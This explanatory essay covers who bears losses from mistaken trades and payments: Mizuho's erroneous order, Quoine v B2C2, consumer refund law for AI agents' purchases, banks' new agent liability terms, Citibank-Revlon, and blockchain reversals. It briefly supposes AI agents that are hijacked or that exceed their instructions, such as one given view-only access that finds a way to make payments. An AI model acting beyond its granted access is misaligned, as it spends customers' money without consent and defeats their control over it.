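The exchange let the trades stand, which left Mizuho owing far more shares than anyone could deliver. The clearing house, which transfers shares and money after a trade, then ordered cash settlement at ¥912,000 a share. Many buyers had paid ¥572,000, the lowest price the exchange permitted that day, so they made ¥340,000 on each share, and Mizuho lost roughly ¥40 billion.

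Some brokers that had profited, including UBS, gave up their gains after public and political pressure. The money went to an industry fund for improving the securities market. Mizuho recovered part of its loss by suing the exchange, which had to pay about ¥10.7 billion. The courts blamed the exchange for failing to halt trading soon enough but reduced the award because Mizuho had been careless too.

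Giving up the brokers' gains therefore did not repair Mizuho's loss, even though the gains came from that loss. The brokers' decision also depended on their reputations and on the small number of large firms involved. Private investors kept their profits, and a trader whose agent lost money to thousands of anonymous buyers could hardly expect those buyers to give up their gains.

### *Quoine v B2C2* and mistakes made by software

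Crypto exchanges often set their own terms for cancelling trades, and courts can decide disputes over those terms under ordinary contract law. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading judgment on mistakes in contracts that software makes without human involvement.

Quoine ran a crypto exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Nobody noticed because an alert was disabled.

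By 19 April few orders remained. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The only ether left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever it had too few market prices to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the two customers paid around 250 times the market rate.

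In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, though the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange hadn't checked that the buyers could pay. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin when the software spent about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine, which ran the exchange, discovered the trades the next day and reversed them without B2C2's agreement, so B2C2 sued.

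#### The contract and the programmer's knowledge

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied instead on a risk statement it had put on its website a month before the trades, which allowed it to cancel a transaction at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this argument because Quoine had not told its users that the statement changed their contract. The statement also dealt with prices the system had miscalculated, whereas both programs had worked as designed. An exchange that wants the power to cancel trades should therefore describe that power clearly and tell its customers about it.

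Quoine's main argument was unilateral mistake, the rule that one side's mistake can sometimes undo a contract. Singapore law recognises two forms. If one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake, the contract is void, as if it had never existed. If the other party only ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. This second form comes from equity, a body of law that gives courts more flexibility to prevent unfair results.

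Four of the five judges found neither form. The two buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the majority considered this a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Its program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to exploit such a mistake. Knowledge gained later, up to the moment of the trade, also counts. Someone who learns of a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when writing the code.

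The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm from unexpected events. Boonen had reduced it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price and had not considered in detail how that might happen. On those facts, the majority upheld the trades.

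Two critics of the trial judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that it is unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. A test that required this would protect almost everyone who trades using software. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake and design the program to take advantage of it. This answers part of the objection, but the majority's test still protects a programmer who never thought about such mistakes, unless a reasonable person would have.

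#### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed with most of the majority's reasoning but would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer.

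Mance thought it was unfair for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as the product of a serious error. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He did not think Quoine's carelessness decided the case, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. The majority considered the email irrelevant because it showed what Boonen knew after the trades. They thought the parties had chosen to let software trade for them without a final human check, and that a court should not add one afterwards.

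Resale also complicates Mance's approach. B2C2's software had sold slightly less than a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that this prevented a reversal, and Mance said that a court could refuse one in equity to protect innocent third parties. But the resales show how little time there may be to undo a trade between machines without harming somebody else.

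The dissent still looks like the better guide for AI agents. An agent built on a language model can choose a price that no programmer imagined, and it may respond differently to the same information on another day, so it makes little sense to look for the programmer's intention. The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had already expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have a mind of its own. A court can apply the dissent's test, which is what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trade, whatever kind of software placed it.

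#### The trust claim and the damages

B2C2 also argued that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, meaning that Quoine controlled it but had to keep it for B2C2's benefit. If an exchange fails, its creditors generally cannot reach assets it holds on trust. The trial judge agreed with B2C2, but the Singapore Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that finding, so B2C2 won only on the contract. The court held that recording each customer's balance separately was not enough to create a trust. Quoine's wallet did not always contain the amounts in its records, and the judges thought the arrangement was more like a bank deposit. They left open whether bitcoin is property that can be held on trust at all.

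B2C2 won its case but did not get its bitcoin back. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the coins because their price had risen so much that returning them would cause Quoine substantial hardship. CoinDesk's *Court Rules Quoine Exchange Liable for Reversing Bitcoin Trades Worth Millions* gives the price as about $1,300 in April 2017 and $3,850 when the trial court ruled in March 2019. Quoine had removed about 3,085 bitcoin from B2C2's account, worth some $4 million in April 2017 and $11.9 million at the time of the ruling.

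*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, May 2019) held that B2C2 could not collect both damages for breach of contract and compensation for breach of trust, since both arose from the same reversal. The judge left to a later hearing whether B2C2 could choose between them, but the appeal removed the trust claim before that hearing took place.

In September 2019, the Singapore International Commercial Court's second ruling in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* dealt with a payment on account. B2C2 asked for $4.19 million, including interest, based on the average of the high and low prices on 20 April 2017, the day of the reversal. Quoine calculated $3.71 million using the day's lowest bitcoin price and highest ether price. The judge ordered Quoine to pay $4 million into court, to stay there until the court directed otherwise.

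This was only an interim sum. B2C2 also intended to claim for the trading opportunities it had lost by not having the bitcoin, which would need evidence from financial experts. Quoine relied on a clause that limited its liability to whatever B2C2 had paid for its services, which would leave B2C2 with very little if it applied. The Singapore International Commercial Court postponed both issues until after the appeal. There seems to be no published judgment that decides either issue or fixes the final sum.

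## Reversing a purchase, card charge or bank payment made by an agent

Shoppers and bank customers have more ways to undo a transaction under consumer law than traders have in markets. A customer whose agent has bought the wrong thing can ask the seller to cancel, dispute the card charge, or tell the bank that the payment was unauthorized. It makes sense to try them in that order, but the deadlines for disputing the charge and notifying the bank keep running while the customer argues with the seller.

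| Route | Deadline | Who has the money during the dispute | What a successful claim restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing from an online purchase, EU and UK | 14 days from delivery | The seller, until the goods or proof of posting arrive | The price and standard delivery |
| Disputing a US credit card charge | 60 days after the issuer sends the statement | The customer, who can hold back the disputed amount | The charge and any interest on it |
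| Reporting an error on a US bank account | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The bank for up to ten business days, then usually the customer | The payment, lost interest and resulting bank fees |
| Claiming an unauthorized payment, EU and UK | Promptly, and within 13 months | Usually the customer, from the next business day | The account as it would have stood without the payment |

These rights belong to consumers, and American businesses have much less protection. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure in advance. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody there authorized it. The same rule covers wire transfers.

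### Cancelling the purchase

Consumers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, so nobody has to work out what the agent was told to do. The consumer usually pays to send the goods back. Since June 2026, EU rules have required websites that take orders to offer a withdrawal button. The right to withdraw does not cover made-to-order goods, or flights and hotel rooms for specific dates, which are among the more expensive things an agent is likely to buy.

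American law gives customers no general right to cancel an online purchase, so they usually depend on the seller's returns policy. Air travel is a partial exception. For flights at least a week away, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers who booked directly cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer may get a full refund if they read the itinerary that evening, but may be left with a useless ticket if they don't read it until a month later.

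A less familiar right comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. The law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 10 lets an individual escape a mistake made when dealing with somebody else's automated agent. Suppose a shopper wants one printer from a store's chatbot but types 11, and the chatbot places the order without offering a chance to correct it. The shopper can undo the order by doing three things on discovering the mistake:

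- promptly telling the store about it, and that the shopper did not intend the order
- taking reasonable steps to return the printers, including following the store's reasonable instructions
- not using the printers or benefiting from them

A shopper who sets up one of the printers and returns the other ten risks losing the right to reverse the purchase. The store's terms cannot remove that right. If the purchase is reversed, neither side owes the other for any change in price.

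The section is hard to apply when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. It covers an error "made by the individual", but the individual may have given the agent the right instructions. A store can also defeat the claim if it showed a confirmation page, and it may argue that this is enough even if only the agent saw it. Where the section does not apply, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern, and the law of mistake did not help Quoine in Singapore.

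### Disputing the card charge

Under American credit card law, the customer can make two arguments. The first is that the charge was unauthorized, in which case the customer owes at most $50. The second is that the customer did not accept the goods or services, or that the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, treats a charge of this second kind as a billing error whether or not anyone authorized the purchase.

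The second argument is often better for an agent's mistake. The customer writes to the card issuer and can refuse to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to two billing cycles but no more than 90 days. During that time, the issuer cannot report the customer as late on that amount. If the customer wins, the issuer removes the charge and any interest on it.

A customer who has accepted the goods cannot use this rule to complain about their quality, so it is wise to leave an unwanted parcel unopened. Acceptance is harder to avoid with digital purchases, because Regulation Z also refers to acceptance by the customer's "designee", and a seller could argue that an agent accepted a subscription by activating it.

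Goodwin warns that customers who dislike what an agent chose have a reason to report the purchase as a failed delivery. The issuer must credit the customer if its investigation supports the claim, but the seller normally bears the loss. Sellers with too many disputes can also face penalties or lose their payment processor. A shop that correctly filled an agent's order can therefore have to pay for the agent's mistake, unless a contract passes the cost to the agent's operator. Goodwin expects large sellers to get such contracts more easily than small ones.

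The payment method also determines who is short of money during the dispute. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, an analysis of UK payment law, Coyle explains that credit card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed amount and stop charging interest on it. With a debit card or bank transfer, the customer's own money has already gone. The same mistake by an agent is therefore less harmful to the customer on a credit card than on a debit card.

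#### Promises from card companies

Card companies can promise more protection than the law requires. American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). This protection helps because it can cover a purchase that was authorized but wrong, so the customer doesn't have to prove that the agent lacked permission. The company still has to decide which purchases count as incorrect.

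Visa's rules for agent purchases focus on preventing disputes and keeping evidence. Goodwin reports that businesses offering these purchases must register with Visa, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce the limits in that instruction and keep detailed records. Businesses that follow the rules avoid Visa's fines, but customers can still sue them when an agent exceeds its authority.

### Claiming an unauthorized bank payment in the United States

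The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect Americans against unauthorized electronic payments from personal accounts. They cover debit cards and most electronic bank transfers, but exclude transfers whose main purpose is buying or selling regulated securities, so they don't apply to an agent's mistaken share trades.

After receiving a report, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it gives the customer a provisional credit. It takes the credit back if it finds no error.

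How much the customer can lose depends on how quickly they report the theft. If a thief steals an agent's password and uses it to take $2,000, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of it loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise this to $500. A customer who does not report the theft within 60 days of the statement can lose everything taken after those 60 days, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. Carelessness does not raise these limits, so a bank cannot charge the customer more because they chose a badly secured agent.

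When the bank confirms an error, it must return the payment, refund any fees it charged because of the error, and pay any interest the customer lost. It can keep fees it would have charged anyway, so the regulation applies a limited version of the counterfactual measure.

### Restoring the account in Europe and the UK

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive requires a bank to return an unauthorized payment and, where applicable, restore the account to the state it would have been in had the payment not happened. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule. The bank normally has until the end of the next business day to do this, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud.

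Suppose a customer has £1,000 in an account and a hijacked agent sends £900 to a stranger. A £400 bill then takes the balance to minus £300, and the bank charges £6 in overdraft interest before the customer notices. Refunding only the £900 would leave the account at £594. Without the unauthorized payment it would have held £600, so the bank owes £906. The bank must also backdate the refund to the day the money left, so that the customer earns interest for the days it was missing.

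In this case, American law would give the customer about the same amount, minus any part of the loss they must bear. The bigger difference is speed, because an American bank can investigate for ten business days before returning any money.

Both systems restore the account balance but largely do not cover the customer's other losses. If the customer had planned to put the £900 into shares that then rose 20%, the restored balance would not include the missed gain of £180. The European directive allows further compensation under contract law, but the customer would have to prove that loss separately.

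Coyle explains that UK banks must prove that they authenticated a payment properly. A bank generally has to refund the customer if it did not carry out strong customer authentication (a check that combines, for example, a password and a phone) when the law required it. That may help when an agent pays without any human check. But if the customer approved the payment with a PIN or fingerprint, it is normally authorized, even if an AI system picked the goods and filled the basket.

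The UK also requires banks to reimburse many fraud victims who were tricked into approving a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. Coyle points out that this scheme assumes the criminal deceived a person. If the criminal deceives an agent instead, the payment may count as authorized even though no person decided to make it, and the customer may not be entitled to a refund under either set of rules.

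A new EU Payment Services Regulation will eventually replace most of the directive's rules on refunds. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, provisionally agreed on it on 27 November 2025. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year, so national laws based on the 2015 directive still governed refunds in December 2026. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the duty to restore the account and added refunds for customers deceived by somebody posing as their bank. That addition would not help a customer whose agent misunderstood its instructions.

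### When the agent had access but exceeded its instructions

Everything so far depends on the meaning of "unauthorized", and people disagree about whether it covers an agent that had legitimate access but did something the customer had forbidden.

Goodwin thinks the question of whether an American bank or its customer bears the loss is "largely settled" in the bank's favor. Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it a card, password or other means of access. The official commentary applies this to a relative or colleague who takes more than the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make payments. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, the customer is liable for a purchase even if they told the agent not to make it.

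Credit card law uses a different test but reaches a similar result. A charge is authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority depends on what the other party could reasonably believe. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights, and the pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving the pilot the card had made the purchases look legitimate.

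This answer is sensible because the bank did not choose the agent and cannot see the customer's private instructions to it. A different answer would also let customers disown only the bad purchases, as with unauthorized trades.

The opposing argument is based on what the customer actually permitted. An agent told to find a shirt but not buy it had no authority to spend anything. A rule about relatives also assumes that the customer knows the person and has some chance of noticing what they are doing, whereas an agent can make dozens of payments before anyone looks. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group for retail banks, is less certain than Goodwin. After a symposium, it concluded that existing consumer rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments".

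Goodwin's reading is probably right when a customer gives an agent a full banking password and the agent overspends. The text of Regulation E is hard to read any other way, and changing the result would probably take new rules. The customer has a stronger case if they gave the agent permission only to view balances and it found a way to make payments, because they never gave it the means to pay. Their case is also stronger if a criminal hijacked the agent, because the criminal who caused the payment had no authority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, has said that customers do not "furnish" access when a thief tricks them out of their login details. A bank would reply that the customer willingly gave the agent the login and the agent then made the payment, so a court could still rule either way.

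Signed mandates might also weaken a shop's argument that a purchase looked authorized, if the shop could have checked the agent's limits and chose not to.

#### What each answer restores

If the shirt purchase was unauthorized, the bank or card issuer refunds the price and any resulting interest and fees. If it was authorized, the bank owes nothing, and the customer is left with the shop's returns policy, a possible card dispute and a claim against the agent's operator.

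That last claim remains available because a payment can be authorized as far as the bank is concerned and still violate the instructions given to the agent. Goodwin considers disputes between customers and operators the greater legal risk, because the payment statutes don't settle them. Courts would have to examine what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it, and the records. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* also suggests that liability could shift to the company providing the AI when its agent acts improperly.

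The operator may owe a different amount from the bank. Suppose the passenger with the one-hour connection has a $500 ticket that cannot be refunded. A usable ticket would have cost $580 that day but now costs $700. The passenger will have spent $1,200 on a trip that should have cost $580, a counterfactual loss of $620. Even a full refund of the first ticket would leave $120 of that loss unpaid.

That sum may be hard to collect because the operator's terms may cap it. Coyle expects most such cases in the UK to count as poor performance of a service, for which consumers can ask for a repeat performance or a price reduction. Neither remedy helps much when the agent has made an expensive purchase that cannot be reversed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but does not cover money lost purely through a payment error.

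### The bank terms of autumn 2026

American banks have been using their contracts to address agents' access to accounts. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that large banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Often the customer had given the agent a username and password, which the banks' terms prohibited. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, linked the problem to the growing popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse.

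According to Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were blocking AI agents, though some of them were also helping Meta design an approved way for agents to gain access. Blocking prevents losses, but it can also stop an agent from cancelling pending payments when the customer is relying on it to do so.

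Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms effective from 24 November, reserves the right to block "certain" outside AI tools rather than banning them all. The bank tells customers who use the others that requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

The agreement itself is firmer, judging by the passages quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). It deems an agent's transactions to be "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", even when someone has fed the agent manipulated information. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves, keep evidence of this, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible for the agent until they notify the bank. Disconnecting the agent in its own settings therefore does not end that responsibility, and the safest course is to tell the bank in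 writing the same day.

Much of this extends a rule that Wells Fargo already applied to people. The previous version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective from May, made customers responsible for everything done by a person they had appointed to use the account, including transactions they "did not want or intend". They remained responsible until they told the bank and the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act. But the people they appointed had their own usernames, and the bank offered tools for limiting some of them to viewing balances. An agent using the customer's own password has no such limits, so the customer is just as responsible for what it does but has less control over it.

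Other banks made similar changes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reported in November that Citi, PNC and Citizens were holding customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. Citi's customers are liable even if somebody hacks the agent, according to the South Korean reporter 송 (2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

#### How far the terms can reach

A contract cannot take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and Wells Fargo's new liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", as Faisal notes. In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorized consumer payment, the act requires the bank to prove that the customer authorized it. The demand for proof that the customer revoked an agent's access should not shift that burden to the customer. If a customer phoned the bank to withdraw the agent's access but kept no record, the call still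 counts as notice, although the customer may struggle to prove it.

The terms therefore change less for consumers than their wording suggests. If Regulation E already treats an agent's payment as authorized, the terms only repeat the law, and they cannot override the regulation if it treats the payment as unauthorized, as it may when an agent is hijacked. The terms could still discourage customers from making valid claims. Businesses are in a worse position because Regulation E does not protect their accounts, which leaves much more to the contract.

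Critics object that customers must bear a risk they cannot see or control. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, told Kiplinger that the position was "the new refund trap" and blamed a lack of repeated identity checks. Nametag sells such checks, so Painter has an interest in the argument. Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long argued that banks should reimburse more fraud victims because banks are better placed to detect suspicious payments. That reasoning works well for hijacked agents, whose payments may look unusual, but it is weaker when an agent buys the wrong shirt from an ordinary shop, since nothing about the payment would alert a bank.

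#### Regulators take an interest

Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance during 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were considering whether banks were unfairly holding customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining major banks' new terms.

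Striking out the terms would not by itself give customers a refund when an agent with their password overspends, because Regulation E's rule about shared access would remain. California could try to go further, since the Electronic Fund Transfer Act allows states to protect consumers more strongly than federal law does, but national banks would probably argue that other federal laws prevent this.

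## Recovering money and tokens from whoever received them

When neither the market nor the bank will undo a transaction, the customer can still ask the recipient to return the money, and can sue for unjust enrichment if the recipient refuses. The recipient need not have done anything wrong, so the customer can sue even a stranger who found an unexpected payment in their account.

Suppose an agent that pays a firm's bills sends $5,000 to the wrong freelancer. The firm must first show that the freelancer received a benefit, which is easy when the benefit is money. It must then show that the benefit came at the firm's expense, which the bank records will prove. Finally, the freelancer must have no valid ground for keeping the money, such as a contract, a debt or a gift.

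The last requirement defeats many claims over an agent's bad purchases. A shop that filled an agent's order can point to the contract of sale, and so can a trader who bought the customer's shares at a fair price. The claim fails unless the customer can first get out of the contract. Claims work best against people who gave nothing in exchange, such as a thief or someone paid by mistake.

A customer who gave an agent too much freedom can still claim against the recipient, because the customer's carelessness is not a defense. In *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court applying New York law, quoted a nineteenth-century case that allowed recovery "however negligent the party paying may have been".

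But the claim is measured by what the recipient gained, which can be much less than the customer lost. The recipient of the Lobstar Wilde tokens, for example, sold them for a fraction of their paper value.

### Money spent in good faith and money already owed

A recipient who relied on the payment may be able to keep some of it under a defense called change of position. If the freelancer honestly believed the $5,000 was a bonus and spent $2,000 of it on a holiday they would not otherwise have taken, many courts would order them to repay only $3,000. Rent would not count, because the freelancer had to pay it anyway. Neither would anything they spent after learning of the mistake, so the customer should tell them about it immediately, even if a lawsuit is months away.

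Another defense, discharge for value, protects a recipient who was owed the money by someone other than the sender. The leading New York case began when Spedley Securities told its bank, Security Pacific, to repay a loan of nearly $2 million from Banque Worms. Spedley then changed its mind, but Security Pacific sent the money anyway. In 1991 New York's highest court let Banque Worms keep it, because the loan was due and Banque Worms did not know the payment was a mistake.

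An operator could easily end up in Security Pacific's position. Suppose its agent uses the operator's money to pay a customer's overdue invoice after the customer has cancelled the instruction. The supplier can probably keep the payment, so the operator would have to seek the money from the customer, whose debt it has paid. But if the agent pays the same invoice twice, the second payment settles no debt and the supplier should return it.

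### Citibank's accidental repayment of Revlon's loan

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and redirect the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required changing three settings, but the staff changed only one, and the three people who approved the payment all wrongly believed that was enough. The software showed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, three years before the loan was due.

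Citibank discovered the error the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, kept roughly $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it. Investors were so doubtful about Revlon that the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a lender that returned a dollar would get back a claim worth perhaps a quarter of that.

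Citibank filed its first lawsuit within a week, and the court quickly barred the managers from moving the money. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could keep it under the discharge-for-value rule. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and the judge thought it reasonable to assume that a sophisticated bank had not sent nearly $1 billion by accident.

The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022, for two reasons. The defense covers only debts that are already due, and Revlon did not have to repay this one until 2023. The managers also had enough warning to make them ask questions:

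- Citibank had not told them that a repayment was coming, although the loan agreement required it to.
- They believed that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the loan at a steep discount instead of paying it in full.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors that was designed to stop the loan from falling due early.

None of the ten managers contacted Citibank or Revlon to check. The test was whether a prudent person who stood to lose money by being wrong would have checked, regardless of what the managers believed. The ruling is therefore useful for payments an AI agent receives, because a court can apply the test without deciding what the agent believed.

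The judges pointed out that returning the money would leave the lenders "exactly where they contracted to be", whereas keeping it would give them a windfall. Pierre Leval, who wrote the ruling, also wrote separately to question whether discharge for value applies to purely accidental payments. Unlike Security Pacific, which meant to pay Spedley's debt, Citibank paid Revlon's by accident. If other courts agree with Leval, an operator will have a better claim when its agent made a payment by accident than when the agent deliberately paid a bill it should not have paid.

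### Tracing the money into what it bought

A claim for a sum of money is worth little against a recipient who cannot pay, and it does not cover any profit the recipient has made. Tracing can help with both problems by letting the claimant follow the money into whatever the recipient bought with it and claim a right to that asset, ahead of the recipient's ordinary creditors.

A recipient who knows a payment was a mistake and invests it bears any loss but cannot keep any gain. Suppose an agent sends $10,000 of a customer's money to the wrong person, who realizes the mistake and buys shares with it. If the shares rise to $15,000, the customer can claim the shares and take the profit. If they fall to $6,000, the customer can instead claim the original $10,000 and use the shares as security for part of it.

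When the recipient has added money of their own, the customer can claim a proportionate share. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man had used at least £20,440 of other people's money to pay two of the five premiums on his life insurance. The policy paid about £1 million when he died. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave the victims a share of the payout in proportion to the premiums their money had paid, which came to at least 40%. His children, who were due to receive the payout, had argued that the victims should get back only the premiums plus interest.

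Courts usually treat an innocent recipient more leniently. American courts are reluctant to take investment profits from someone who did not know the money was someone else's. English courts may refuse to recognize any right to the asset unless the recipient learned of the mistake while still holding the money. This seems fair, because an innocent recipient believed they were risking their own money.

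Tracing also has practical limits. If the recipient spent the money on a holiday, there is nothing left to claim, and anyone who sold the recipient something in good faith can normally keep the payment. Crypto tokens are easy to follow on a public ledger until they reach an exchange that pools its customers' holdings.

A recipient who is slow to return an asset may also have to compensate the owner if its price falls. The South Korean news article *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026) describes a 2024 ruling against the operator of Upbit, a crypto exchange. Upbit had received a customer's Luna tokens by mistake and did not return them before their price collapsed. The court awarded the customer about 147 million won (roughly $100,000).

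### Why nobody can cancel a confirmed blockchain transfer

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. To send tokens, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and the computers check that the signature is valid and the balance is large enough. They do not check whether the owner, or the owner's agent, meant to send that amount. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, no bank or card company can cancel it. A refund is a separate transfer in the other direction, as the payments company Eco explains, and there is no dispute process like the ones card networks run.

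There are still four ways to get tokens back.

| Method | Who has to act | What the customer gets back | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the tokens | The recipient | Whatever the recipient agrees to return | The recipient is dishonest or impossible to identify |
| Freezing them | The company that issued the token | Nothing at first, but the tokens stay where they are | The token has no issuer, or the recipient has already exchanged it |
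| Holding payments in escrow | An arbiter chosen in advance | The original payment | The agent paid outside the escrow |
| Rewriting the ledger | Most of the people who run the network | Whatever the new ledger assigns to the customer | The loss is too small for the network to care about |

Citibank got 43% of its principal back within days by asking the recipients to return it. Those recipients were identifiable investment firms with reputations, whereas the owner of a blockchain address may be anonymous. If the address belongs to an exchange, the exchange probably knows which customer received the tokens, and a court can order it to disclose the name.

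The issuers of dollar-backed tokens, such as Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, can freeze them by blocking an address from moving them. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the victim. Circle generally waits for a legal order, which may be too slow, since a thief can exchange USDC for ether in less than a minute. Ether and bitcoin have no such issuer, so nobody can freeze them at an address the holder controls.

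#### Escrow with a refund period

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) makes it possible to recover a payment before it becomes final. The protocol is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold tokens. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Circle Introduces Refund Protocol*, the contract locks each payment and records its value, the recipient's address and a refund address. In a dispute, an arbiter either releases the payment to the recipient or sends it to the refund address. The arbiter cannot send it anywhere else, so a corrupt arbiter could decide a dispute wrongly but could not take the money.

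Escrow makes sellers wait for their money. It also doesn't protect against payments that bypass it, and an attacker who hijacks an agent will ask for a direct transfer. An operator would have to prevent the agent from paying unfamiliar recipients except through escrow.

The arbiter can make mistakes too, especially if it is another AI system. In a sample application from Arc, a blockchain that Circle developed, an OpenAI model compares a freelancer's work with the agreed criteria, and the contract then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. If the model misjudges the work, the wrong person gets the money and the payment is final, so it would be sensible to let either side ask for a human decision before the money is sent.

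### Rewriting the ledger

The people who run a blockchain can change its records if enough of them agree to run new software. The best-known example followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave the people running Ethereum time to respond.

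In July most of the network adopted a change that moved the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could collect their share. They got back ether rather than its dollar value. Some users thought the ledger should never be altered and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held the stolen coins.

The DAO fork left everyone else's transactions in place, which was possible because the stolen ether had not moved on to anyone else. The fork is often called a rollback, but a true rollback restores the whole ledger to an earlier moment and erases all later transactions, including honest ones.

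On 27 December 2025, an attacker created 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens on Flow, a smaller blockchain, and took $3.9 million out through bridges, according to Noda (2026), in *Flow's $3.9M Exploit and the Rollback That Almost Was*. A bridge takes tokens on one blockchain and releases an equivalent amount on another. Flow's developers halted the network and planned to roll it back to a point before the attack, but they did not go through with the rollback.

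If someone had honestly used a bridge to move $1,000 out of Flow after that point, a rollback would restore the $1,000 on Flow but couldn't take back the $1,000 the bridge had released on the other blockchain. That person would have the money twice, and the bridge would be short. Someone who had moved $1,000 into Flow would lose it unless the bridge paid them back, because the rollback would erase the money's arrival but not its departure from the other blockchain. A shop that had shipped a laptop in the meantime would lose both the laptop and the payment for it.

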